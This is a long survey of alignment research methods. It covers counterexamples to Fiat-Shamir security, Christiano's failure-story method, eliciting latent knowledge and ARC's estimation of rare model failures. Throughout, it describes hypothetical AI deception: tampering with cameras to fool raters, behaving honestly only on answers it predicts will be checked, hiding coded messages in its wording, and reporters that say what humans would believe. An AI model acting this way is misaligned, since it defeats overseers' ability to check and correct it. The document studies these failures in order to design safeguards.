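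The attack showed that a natural protocol in commercial use can be secure in the random oracle model and insecure with every hash function. It didn't break any hash function, it doesn't apply to every use of Fiat-Shamir, and it requires the attacker to get the verifier to accept a program that contains the malicious code. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University told Quanta Magazine that real applications were unlikely to choose such a program, since others would be more efficient. Canetti replied, in effect, that programmers modify complex code all the time and an attacker could slip something in. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considered the situation "highly contrived" and expected no practical attacks, but accepted that the result rules out any general proof that Fiat-Shamir is secure.

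Thaler worried more about ordinary programming mistakes, and later events supported this. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports a bug in six proof systems that let an attacker prove impossible statements. The bug was not due to any idealization; the systems computed their challenges before fixing all of the public claim, so the attacker could adjust the claim afterwards. One of the six was Expander, the Polyhedra product that Khovratovich and colleagues had attacked.

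### How designers responded

Polyhedra quickly released a patch based on a change the three researchers had suggested. The patch relies on the fact that the malicious program has to contain the hash function, so the attack cannot work if the rules admit only programs simpler than that function. This restricts the method to a smaller domain. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, consider such limits highly impractical because good hash functions are simple and the programs people want to check are large.

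Their own repair makes the challenges harder to compute. Before getting a challenge, the prover has to solve a puzzle that takes more work than the entire program under inspection could do, so the program cannot predict its own challenges. The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly. The repair doesn't require anyone to recognize a malicious program, so it would work even if the attacker had scrambled the code to hide its purpose.

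Arnon and Yogev also identify where the old proof goes wrong. It fixes the protocol and the program before introducing the random function, so the program has no access to the function. In reality the function is a small piece of code that any program can include. They therefore use a different idealized model, in which the program can also query the random function. The known attacks on ordinary Fiat-Shamir succeed in this model, and the repaired version is provably secure in it. The security proof covers only protocols with three messages, and Arnon and Yogev acknowledge that an attack could still exploit something their model leaves out. Their model still relies on an unrealistic random function, but it successfully relaxes the idealization by dropping the assumption that hid the problem.

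New cases have continued to appear. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to proof systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora. Fenzi also gives a remedy, proving that if the first challenge is computed from the generated statement instead of from the program, the protocol is as secure as it would be without the generating program. This history fits Demski's rule that one counterexample may stand for a whole family. Each scheme from around 2000 was absurd in isolation, but they all exploited the fact that a real hash function is a program.

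### Who controls the strange part?

One explanation for the different fates is that nobody chooses a linear program in order to hit the bad cube. An airline's programs, for example, come from the flights it has to crew. An attacker chooses an input *because* it makes the system fail, which is one reason cryptographers prefer pessimistic assumptions. In terms of the average-case standard, the attacker can put the whole distribution $D$ on a single bad case, however rare that case used to be. Smoothed analysis would also help a cryptographer little, because it assumes that noise is added after the adversary chooses an input, and nobody adds noise to a real attacker's input.

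This is largely right, but it doesn't explain why cryptographers kept the random oracle model for so long after 1998, when they also faced attackers. The early counterexamples needed a strange scheme as well as a hostile input, and designers, who want security, had no reason to choose such a scheme. A system that will prove statements about almost any program gives attackers part of that choice, because the self-referential trick that once had to be built into the scheme can now be inside a program they wrote. Thaler and Canetti disagree mostly about how often an attacker would really have that much control.

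The explanation is also incomplete for the simplex method. Suppose a prankster submits the worst possible input, the cube in 50 dimensions, to a website that solves linear programs with Bland's rule. The owner only has to notice that the job is taking too long, stop it and try another method, and loses only some computer time. A slow run is easy to notice, whereas a false proof that passes verification looks exactly like a true one. The counterexample would matter much more if a machine had to solve a linear program every millisecond to avoid a crash, even if nobody chose the inputs maliciously.

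A good record is also stronger evidence for the simplex method than for the random oracle model. People have used the simplex method since 1948, and its record is good evidence about new programs that resemble the old ones. Years without a known attack are weaker evidence, because attackers keep looking and need to succeed only once. By Halevi's own reasoning, his mirage had become less likely by 2024, but then a researcher asked to check the wording of a prize helped to find an attack. This shows that the absence of attacks partly reflected where people had looked, though it doesn't show that the many signature schemes with proofs in the model are insecure.

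An alignment proposal can be in the cryptographer's position even without an attacker, because training for approval is itself a form of adversarial selection. The self-inspecting program has a close counterpart in an AI that can predict which of its answers will be checked. If developers plan to keep an AI honest by checking a random 10 of every 100 answers, an AI that could predict the selection would need to be honest only on those 10. Developers can prevent this by drawing the sample after the AI has committed to its answers, as the professor does with the hat. But they also need to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, as the professor can.

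## From human feedback to eliciting latent knowledge: rejection by any plausible failure story

The professor can mark any answer once its box is open, but an advanced AI might propose plans that nobody can mark, because no human understands what they would lead to. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the preference training that OpenAI described in 2017, wanted a training method that would stay safe even in that case. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes looking for one by thinking of an algorithm, then trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he succeeds, he rejects the algorithm and thinks of another.

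He also rejects an algorithm if it is uncompetitive, meaning it costs much more or works much worse than the ordinary, unsafe way of building the same system. A safe method that made AI a hundred times more expensive would do little good if other developers kept using the unsafe one.

Christiano chose this strict rule because most safety techniques depend on what neural networks learn and how they behave in new situations, and nobody knows these facts about future systems. An algorithm with no plausible failure story should work whatever the facts turn out to be. He also thought the work might go faster this way, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that survives at 25–50%. If the search failed, he expected it to reveal simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems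 inevitable, which he thought would be worth knowing about.

For an algorithm that survived the search for failure stories, Christiano expected at best some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to break it, not a proof of safety. He also wanted experiments to continue in parallel.

### What makes a story plausible?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he could tell when a failure story was compelling enough that he should look for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until proven implausible. This standard is easy for the breaker to meet and puts the burden of proof on the builder.

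Shah also pointed out that one story seems to defeat every proposal: the developers overlook some circumstance, the AI has learned a rule that goes wrong there, and disaster follows. Christiano replied that he starts from something like this and then adds detail about what exactly the AI learned, why training favoured that over something harmless, and why it ends in catastrophe. If the details contradict each other, or anything he knows about the world, he gives up the story. He can't fill in every detail, so at some point he has to judge that the rest could be filled in. Shah liked the method but did not expect to be able to reproduce that judgement, at least not yet, so two careful people could apply the same rule to the same proposal and reach different verdicts.

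### Human feedback and iterated amplification

Christiano gives three examples, the first of which is a version of training on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what its cameras would show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating. The failure story goes as follows:

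1. The AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do.
2. Some plans gain influence in ways that the AI can predict but the raters cannot see or understand.
3. That influence could be used to feed the cameras a convincing fiction.
4. The fiction can look better than any real future, so the search picks a plan that creates it.

The robot hand that hovered in front of its camera was a crude example of the same failure. Christiano thought the full story was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He still rejected human feedback as a worst-case solution because he could find no contradiction in the story. He tests the story by trying to make it more concrete. For example, an AI designing a computing cluster might change settings in a way that opens a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker, who corrupts the benchmarks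 people use to judge the cluster.

Iterated amplification, Christiano's earlier proposal, is meant to give the raters better help. A person who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, hands those to AI assistants and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce these combined answers directly. With its help, the person can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If every assistant stays honest, oversight improves as the AI becomes more capable. Debate, a related proposal, also uses AI to help people judge AI.

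In the failure story for this whole family of proposals, an AI learns how the physical world works from an enormous number of videos, as gradient descent searches a vast range of possible models for a good one. That search takes far more computation than the trained AI can do when it answers a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous to store in the AI's parameters, so nobody can divide the work among assistants. The finished model can predict things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. Developers need the model to keep up with their competitors, but if they use it, they may choose a plan in which off-screen computers hack the cameras, and the assistants have no way of finding out.

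Shah recalled that critics had raised a simpler version in about 2016, asking how people who each know only one language could oversee a translation between two. A neural network can learn the connection between the languages from a large amount of text, but none of those people has that knowledge.

Christiano's answer suggests that his practice was looser than his rule. He said he had probably always been able to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail. Until mid-2017 he thought something like it could work without too many big changes, because the learning might happen inside the tree of smaller questions. By early 2018 he had decided that it needed fundamentally new ingredients. So he kept the proposal for as long as he could imagine a repair, and he said there is no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

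### Imitative generalization and the computer that contains itself

Imitative generalization was meant to supply one of those ingredients. Gradient descent usually searches among models that no human can read. Here the search would cover only explanations that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, and it would look for one that seems plausible and also lets people predict the data. In simplified form, each explanation $h$ of the data $D$ gets the score

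$$\log_2 P(h) + \log_2 P(D \mid h).$$

The first term measures how plausible the explanation is in advance, and the second measures how well people can predict the data once they have the explanation. With a good enough explanation, people could predict the video and tell whether someone had hacked the camera.

In Christiano's failure story, the best explanation is a description of the world in terms of atoms and a recipe for reading the video data off the simulated atoms of a computer. People who followed it could predict every pixel. To learn what was happening to the people in the scene, they would also need a dictionary identifying which arrangements of atoms are people. Suppose the dictionary takes 200 bits to write down. Each bit halves the prior probability, so adding the dictionary lowers the first term by 200. The second term stays the same because the dictionary doesn't improve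 the predictions, so the search leaves it out.

Christiano found this story inconsistent, so under the rules of the game the builder had won the round. The AI's computer is part of the world it has to predict, so a complete simulation would have to track every atom of the machine that runs it. No computer can do that, because recording the state of one atom takes many atoms.

The failure story could be revised, however. An AI that can't simulate every atom has to model some parts of the world more roughly, but it could still think in terms that are lower-level than human concepts or alien to them. The dictionary would again use resources without improving predictions, so the search would still drop it. Christiano concluded that this version probably could happen, and he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

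The breaker's idealization was the perfect simulation, and Christiano relaxed it just as one would relax a builder's idealization. A builder who had stopped at the inconsistency would have kept a seriously flawed proposal. If the failure had disappeared without the perfect simulation, people would have learned nothing about real systems from the counterexample.

### The guarded diamond

By the end of all three stories, the AI has worked out that the camera footage is misleading, but the people have not. Later in 2021, Christiano and colleagues treated this as a problem in its own right. They imagine a building that guards a diamond, with an AI controlling its many sensors and machines. The AI chooses the actions whose predicted camera footage looks best to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

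The AI contains a predictor, which uses the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. If the camera will show a diamond only because a thief will leave a fake, the predictor must account for the fake to predict the footage correctly. In that sense it knows that the real diamond is gone. The developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to report what the predictor knows.

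The obvious strategy is to train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and to hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Training could produce either of two very different reporters:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.
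- The **human simulator** looks only at the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the training scenes, so the training data do not favour the direct translator, which is the honest one. If the people who label the scenes ever make a mistake, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. The two give different answers only when a plan fools people, in which case the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

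Christiano and colleagues limit what the breaker can count as a failure. The AI must understand the question, the answer must be plainly wrong, and the AI must know that it is wrong. A reporter hasn't failed if it hesitates over whether a diamond with one replaced atom is still the same diamond. These limits make the breaker's job harder and keep philosophical disputes about knowledge out of the game.

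### Trying to rule out the human simulator

The developers could separate the two reporters by collecting labels that an ordinary observer would get wrong. They could ask a person to operate the building, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of a hundred security flaws, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who happens to consider only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the trick. A reporter that imitates the observer would then give a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator would give the right one.

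The breaker answers with a better human simulator. It imitates a person who systematically checks every flaw a human could think of, and so finds number 9. In training, its answers are as good as the direct translator's. It fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder could respond by expanding what humans know. AI assistants could speed up science so much that people come to understand everything the predictor understands, including the transistors. Christiano and colleagues grant the builder that these assistants would be honest and capable. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling science. They give the example of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, and suggest that a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take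 far more resources to train. If so, any competitive budget would run out while the predictor still knew things that people don't. This counterexample depends on the demand for competitiveness, so a developer willing to spend any amount could ignore it.

Other strategies keep the data unchanged and penalize the human simulator for how it works. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, so a penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator. But the translator has to grow with the predictor. Suppose the human simulator always needs a million parameters, while the direct translator needs one for every ten variables in the predictor. The translator needs only 100,000 parameters when the predictor has a million variables, but it needs 100 million when the predictor has a billion, and the penalty then favours the simulator.

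A subtler proposal penalizes reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's calculation. The predictor works out the theft before the final footage, so an honest reporter can answer early, whereas the human simulator needs the footage. The breaker imagines a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe while the theft is still uncertain. A reporter that answers as soon as it can settle *either* question finishes sooner than an honest one, and it says the diamond is safe.

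Some of these counterexamples are stronger than others. Christiano and colleagues note that a penalty on computing time might favor the direct translator, because it could reuse work the predictor has already done, while the human simulator would have to reason from scratch. The penalty fails only if human-style reasoning about the training scenes takes fairly little computation, and they could not show that it does. They leave that strategy open for further research. They also say that their argument against another strategy, checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many scenes, is far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

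### A contest for builders

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's organization, then invited the public to submit proposals. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people sent in 30 proposals in the first round, and eight of them shared $70,000. By the time the contest ended in February 2022, ARC had received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000.

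A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK, but it had to survive every counterexample the center had already published. The center then described new counterexamples that covered all the main families of entries.

Many entrants proposed to reward a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI, for example one that has to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help with this, but a reporter could also hide information in its choice of words, much as two card players might agree that "lovely weather" means a good hand. The center considered such a channel almost always available, so proposals defeated by it earned only an honourable mention. Better versions removed the wording and checked that the answers were consistent. The breaker could defeat those only by supposing that the reporter could hide its message in answers about facts that observations leave open,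 such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The center considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded these versions prizes.

Sam Marks won a prize for a different idea, which was to penalize a reporter for abrupt changes in its answers. In a series of imagined thefts, a screen with a fake picture goes up in front of the camera, faster each time. Once the screen moves fast enough to fall between two frames, a human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the world has barely changed. The breaker replies that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which adding "not" is a tiny change that greatly alters the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly too.

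Demski, whose account of the game opened this subject, was also among the winners. Demski's proposal would change the predictor's internal state until the reporter gave a different answer, rerun the later calculations, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. The counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds them, it treats them as a code for which scenario to present as true, and gives answers consistent with that scenario.

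Several of the counterexamples depend on the premise that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. This could well be true of a predictor far more complex than a person. But a builder who showed that it is false for some important class of AI systems would answer a whole family of counterexamples at once.

The center's prizes also amount to a finer standard than Christiano's rule. Under the rule, any plausible failure story is enough to reject a proposal, and all rejected proposals count as equal. The center ranked them by how much the breaker had to assume to defeat them. This ranking is useful to anyone who, like developers, has to choose between imperfect methods.

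In one family of entries, builders proposed training a model on the judgements of better and better evaluators and then asking it what an even better evaluator would say. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revives a similar idea for language models, training them at many labeled levels of oversight so that in use they can draw on what they know about an ideal evaluator. The center's 2022 counterexample still applies in the worst case. A model may learn only how evaluators at the levels it has seen produce their judgements, and when given a level that no real evaluator ever produced, it may treat the label as a mistake.

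### Are the imagined networks too simple?

No real network simulates every atom or reasons with a neat diagram of probabilities, so critics doubted that stories about such networks could reveal much about real ones. *My research methodology* answers that real networks will be messy but will probably do some of the same things, such as drawing logical conclusions and modelling physics at some level of detail. Christiano doubted that a safety method that fails on simple thinking would succeed on complex thinking, because he had never seen a method that needs complexity to work. A larger, messier network is more likely to contain *some* part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout. If a method passed the simple cases but failed the complex ones, he would turn to the complex ones.

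Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the post, asked why the example of cryptography didn't make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a system's security proof fails to cover, and that the problem is mostly one of priorities. The history of the random oracle model gives him some support. Theorists had known about contrived versions of the attack on Fiat-Shamir for decades, but people who built on the method had not.

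His reply is weaker against someone who accepts that the simple cases are possible but thinks they are rare. Real networks might represent "the diamond is gone" in a way a reporter can easily find, and training might favour the direct translator for reasons nobody can yet explain. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the obvious strategy may work in practice, but they reject relying on it in advance for systems of any size. They also expect that the best practical attempt at ELK would still use many of the ideas they rejected. In the terms used earlier, this restricts most of the proposals and rejects only the claim that they work in every case.

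### A theorem and some experiments

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. They call an AI honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. Suppose an evaluator marks the AI's answers correctly throughout training but would make mistakes in other situations. If the training method does not favor any of the AIs that do equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern the AI can learn, every AI that performs as well as possible is dishonest.

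The theorem applies to training that depends only on behaviour, and it rules out only a guarantee that the trained network will be honest. Real training is more likely to produce some networks than others that perform equally well, but nobody can yet show that it favours honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also make the builder's task easier than it really is by assuming that people and AI describe the world with the same variables. This removes the problem of translating from alien concepts, which defeated imitative generalization. Honesty still can't be guaranteed under this assumption, which makes the impossibility result more convincing.

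The remaining hope is to look inside the network, which recent experiments have tried with language models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs no human labels. The method starts with a few random labels and adds more one at a time, choosing for each example the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and resolving contradictions as it goes. On small training sets, a model trained on the resulting labels can do as well as one trained on correct labels.

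Such methods rely on truth being what makes a set of answers consistent, but other properties can do this too. If a model tracks a character's beliefs, the character's opinions about a statement and its opposite will also be opposed. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods under such conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They took school maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and made a randomly chosen solution stand out, for instance by saying that a character agreed with it. The methods did worse the more noticeable this irrelevant feature was. On political statements from a fact-checking site, most methods picked up the statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether it was accurate. Combining several methods only partly helped.

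This is the human simulator problem on a small scale, because what people would believe can also be easier to find than the truth. The experiments make the failure story more credible, since the failure didn't depend on imagining a strange network. They don't show how often it would occur in the most capable systems. The maths tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the methods had to evaluate each answer without any written reasoning.

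Apparent successes also need checking. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, may seem to have found hidden knowledge if it predicts whether an answer is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with ten visible features of the written answers, such as length and completeness. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the visible features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many of the model's wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, so there was little hidden knowledge to find in that test. The network may still contain hidden knowledge, but an experiment can show this only where the answer looks right and the network has the information to tell that it is wrong.

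Natural examples of models withholding knowledge are rare, and the hidden knowledge in earlier test models was too easy to extract. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) therefore still had to train a model to withhold knowledge in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

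## Estimating rare failures from a model's weights: a counterexample that changed the claim

The Alignment Research Center has since moved from asking what a network knows to asking how often it would do something catastrophic. Developers usually estimate such rates by sampling, which means running the model on many inputs and counting the failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion and they run it a million times, they have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without having to observe a failure. It calls this low probability estimation.

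ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how the estimate could be used to train a model to avoid rare catastrophic failures. Developers would build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that investigate each output at length, to label outputs as catastrophic or harmless. One optimization process would search for kinds of input that raise the estimated failure rate, while training would change the model to lower it. Sampling can't guide such training when failures are rare, because a batch without failures provides no signal for reducing them.

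In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for about one input in a million, and the structure of the model and its inputs shows that the three are independent. The failure rate is therefore

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Someone who didn't know the structure would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see one failure. Someone who knew it could estimate each condition separately, with about three million samples in total. At a million samples per second, that is the difference between more than 30,000 years and three seconds. (A million samples contain only one expected hit per condition, so a precise estimate might take a hundred times as many, or five minutes.)

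This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the failure rate would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A good explanation of the network has to include any such correlation.

ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Instead, an algorithm would use them to compute the estimate. This avoids a problem with several proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, which failed because they needed people to understand whatever the AI had learned.

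### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that an estimator that reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. In the average-case form, the network $M_\theta$ has random weights $\theta$. The estimator $G$ receives the weights and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. Its error has to satisfy

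$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\left(G(\theta,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\operatorname{Var}_x(M_\theta(x))\right].$$

The left-hand side is the mean squared error of the estimate, and the right-hand side is the error that $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples would give. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for instance, the comparison is with 10,000 samples.

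The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, its estimate may never rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 for each string of 20 bits, a rough analysis predicts an average of 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep the prediction of 0 for the inputs it hasn't checked, so its estimate would be 100 divided by the roughly one million possible inputs, or about 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, the estimator can reach that answer only with an explanation of why.

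This rule looks unreasonable for an ordinary network, and such an estimator can be much worse than sampling if the explanation is poor. The rule makes more sense for a network that may behave well on exactly the inputs people test.

ARC asks only that the estimator do as well as sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. If a network's output depends on 1,024 effectively random cases and there is time to check 512 of them, no method can do much better than checking those 512. ARC expects much larger gains over sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

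### What works for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) establishes a case of the principle for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The method tracks cumulants, numbers that summarize a probability distribution, without ever running the network on an input. The first two kinds of cumulant give the averages and how the values vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve.

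1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow a bell curve.
2. Work out how each table of weights changes them.
3. Approximate the effect of the fixed function with a polynomial, and update the cumulants again.
4. After the last layer, read off the average output.

For a network of width $n$ (the number of units in each layer) and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided the fixed functions are polynomials and the error target is small enough. In experiments at width 256, the method needed roughly a thousandth of the computation that sampling did for networks with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

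The results on rare events matter more for safety. With four hidden layers and a budget equal to 5,695 samples, the method's typical error stayed below 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. Sampling on that budget would usually produce no such event, so the estimate would be zero. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes more wall-clock time than sampling, because nobody has optimized the code for hardware.

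Rare failures are harder to estimate in trained networks. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports earlier tests, from 2024, on small trained language models. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for that. A few low-order cumulants capture most of what matters in random networks, but training can make particular higher-order ones important, and the method would have no way to identify which to track. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with the step from one stage of training to the next still missing. The average-case studies of the simplex method had a similar limitation, since random linear programs lacked the structure of real ones.

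### The obfuscation counterexample

The most ambitious version of the plan would be a method that can explain any finished network. Cryptography gives a strong reason to think no such method exists.

To obfuscate a program is to scramble its code so that it still does the same thing but nobody can see how. Most cryptographers believe that a powerful form of this, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible for every program. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes it as code from which no feasible analysis can learn anything beyond the program's behaviour. A neural network is a program, so someone could obfuscate one. (The formal guarantee is somewhat weaker. It says that if two equally long programs behave identically, nobody can tell which of them the scrambled code came from. This is enough to hide the original mechanism, but showing that it also prevents a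 good estimate of the failure rate takes further argument.)

Suppose someone obfuscates the system with the three conditions. In the original, three separate tests are visible in the code, so a few million samples are enough. Obfuscation hides the tests, and if we can learn about the program only by running it, the estimate again takes about $10^{18}$ samples.

Estimation can sometimes work even when a model uses cryptography. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives the probability of that hash. Unlike in the counterexample, the estimator knows that the model is computing a hash function.

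The obfuscated network is contrived, like the early counterexamples to the random oracle model, and ordinary training does not run a cryptographer's scrambling program. ARC did not exclude such networks from its claim for being unlikely, because it wants estimates that stay accurate even for a deceptive model. Winer therefore accepts that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

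### Watching the training

ARC's answer is to follow the network while it is learning. Whenever training adds structure to the weights, a second process records it as advice for the estimator. An obfuscated program has a short explanation, which consists of the original program and a record of the scrambling. That explanation is hard to find afterwards, but a process that follows the scrambling from the start can record it along the way.

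ARC states this as a separate version of the principle. Let $s$ stand for all the random choices made in training. A training algorithm $T$ turns them into weights $T(s)$. For every such algorithm there should be an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same choices into advice $E(s)$, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\left[\left(G(T(s),E(s),c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\left[\operatorname{Var}_x(M_{T(s)}(c,x))\right].$$

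Here $c$ is a randomly chosen question about the network. Without $c$, the advice could contain just the one answer the estimator needs. If the explaining algorithm takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a minor drawback if it avoids a catastrophe.

The advice is also supposed to keep up with what the model learns about the world. Suppose a model discovers that a new refrigerant works well but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows this. If the fact enters the advice when it enters the weights, an estimate of the harm from the model's plans can account for it.

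A practical problem arises with models trained before ARC's method existed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, considers a company that only adapts such a model. He thought ARC's position was that this could be fatal to the plan, and that the company might have to train a new model from scratch. Outside auditors who receive only the finished weights would have the same problem.

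### The no-coincidence principle

Even an observer who sees all of training can record an explanation only if one exists. ARC therefore relies on the principle that if a computation does something very surprising, there is a structural reason. It calls this the no-coincidence principle, a name it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. ARC adds that the reason, in the right formal language, should not be much longer than a statement of the surprising fact.

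For example, a reversible circuit rearranges the possible strings of bits, and 4-bit strings can be rearranged in about 21 trillion ways. If a circuit that looks random returns every string unchanged, there is presumably a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first. Under the principle, a simple probability argument can be wrong, but there should then be a better argument that explains why.

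A surprising fact with no short explanation would refute the principle. Matolcsi's most worrying candidate is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. According to Matolcsi, this more or less committed ARC to believing either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation.

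This would be hard to turn into a decisive refutation. ARC has no complete formal language for explanations, so its defenders can always say that nobody has found the right one yet. Even a long proof of the conjecture wouldn't rule out a short informal reason why it is true.

Failure on actual networks would be easier to recognize. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less likely than not that people can find them for neural networks with reasonable effort. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he says that ARC will give up on a method if it scales worse than training. He also admits that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. If the agenda is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

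### Matolcsi's obstacles

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become sceptical of its plan. He puts the chance that the full plan works at about 0%, and reports that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano put it at about 10% in 2026. ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to people who want to understand the objections.

His greatest worry is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation of the network can't include the whole history of American politics. But if the method can accept such facts without explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which a deceptive model would make appear true. ARC's reply, posted in 2026 under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that the method must explain everything that happens inside the computation and should accept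 only facts about the data without explanation, preferring the simplest ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact about the data, whereas the claim about good behaviour is about as complicated as the model itself.

Matolcsi also feared that the search for explanations would waste effort. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. An explanation-finder that tried to rediscover Newton's theory could use up its budget before it found any sign of deception. ARC replied that it no longer plans to divide effort among particular facts. It wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about the network. The estimator would handle unstructured details by spending more time on them. This plan is clearer than the earlier one, but it doesn't show that training can produce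 such an explanation.

Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) raises two further objections. The first is that a model's failure rate on real inputs can depend on how people write, and the weights may not contain that information. Suppose an AI fails only on messages that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 messages. If the three are independent, the failure rate is eight in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000. ARC held that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi accepts that this may be enough to catch a scheming model, but after more than a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what "the model's own knowledge" meant here.

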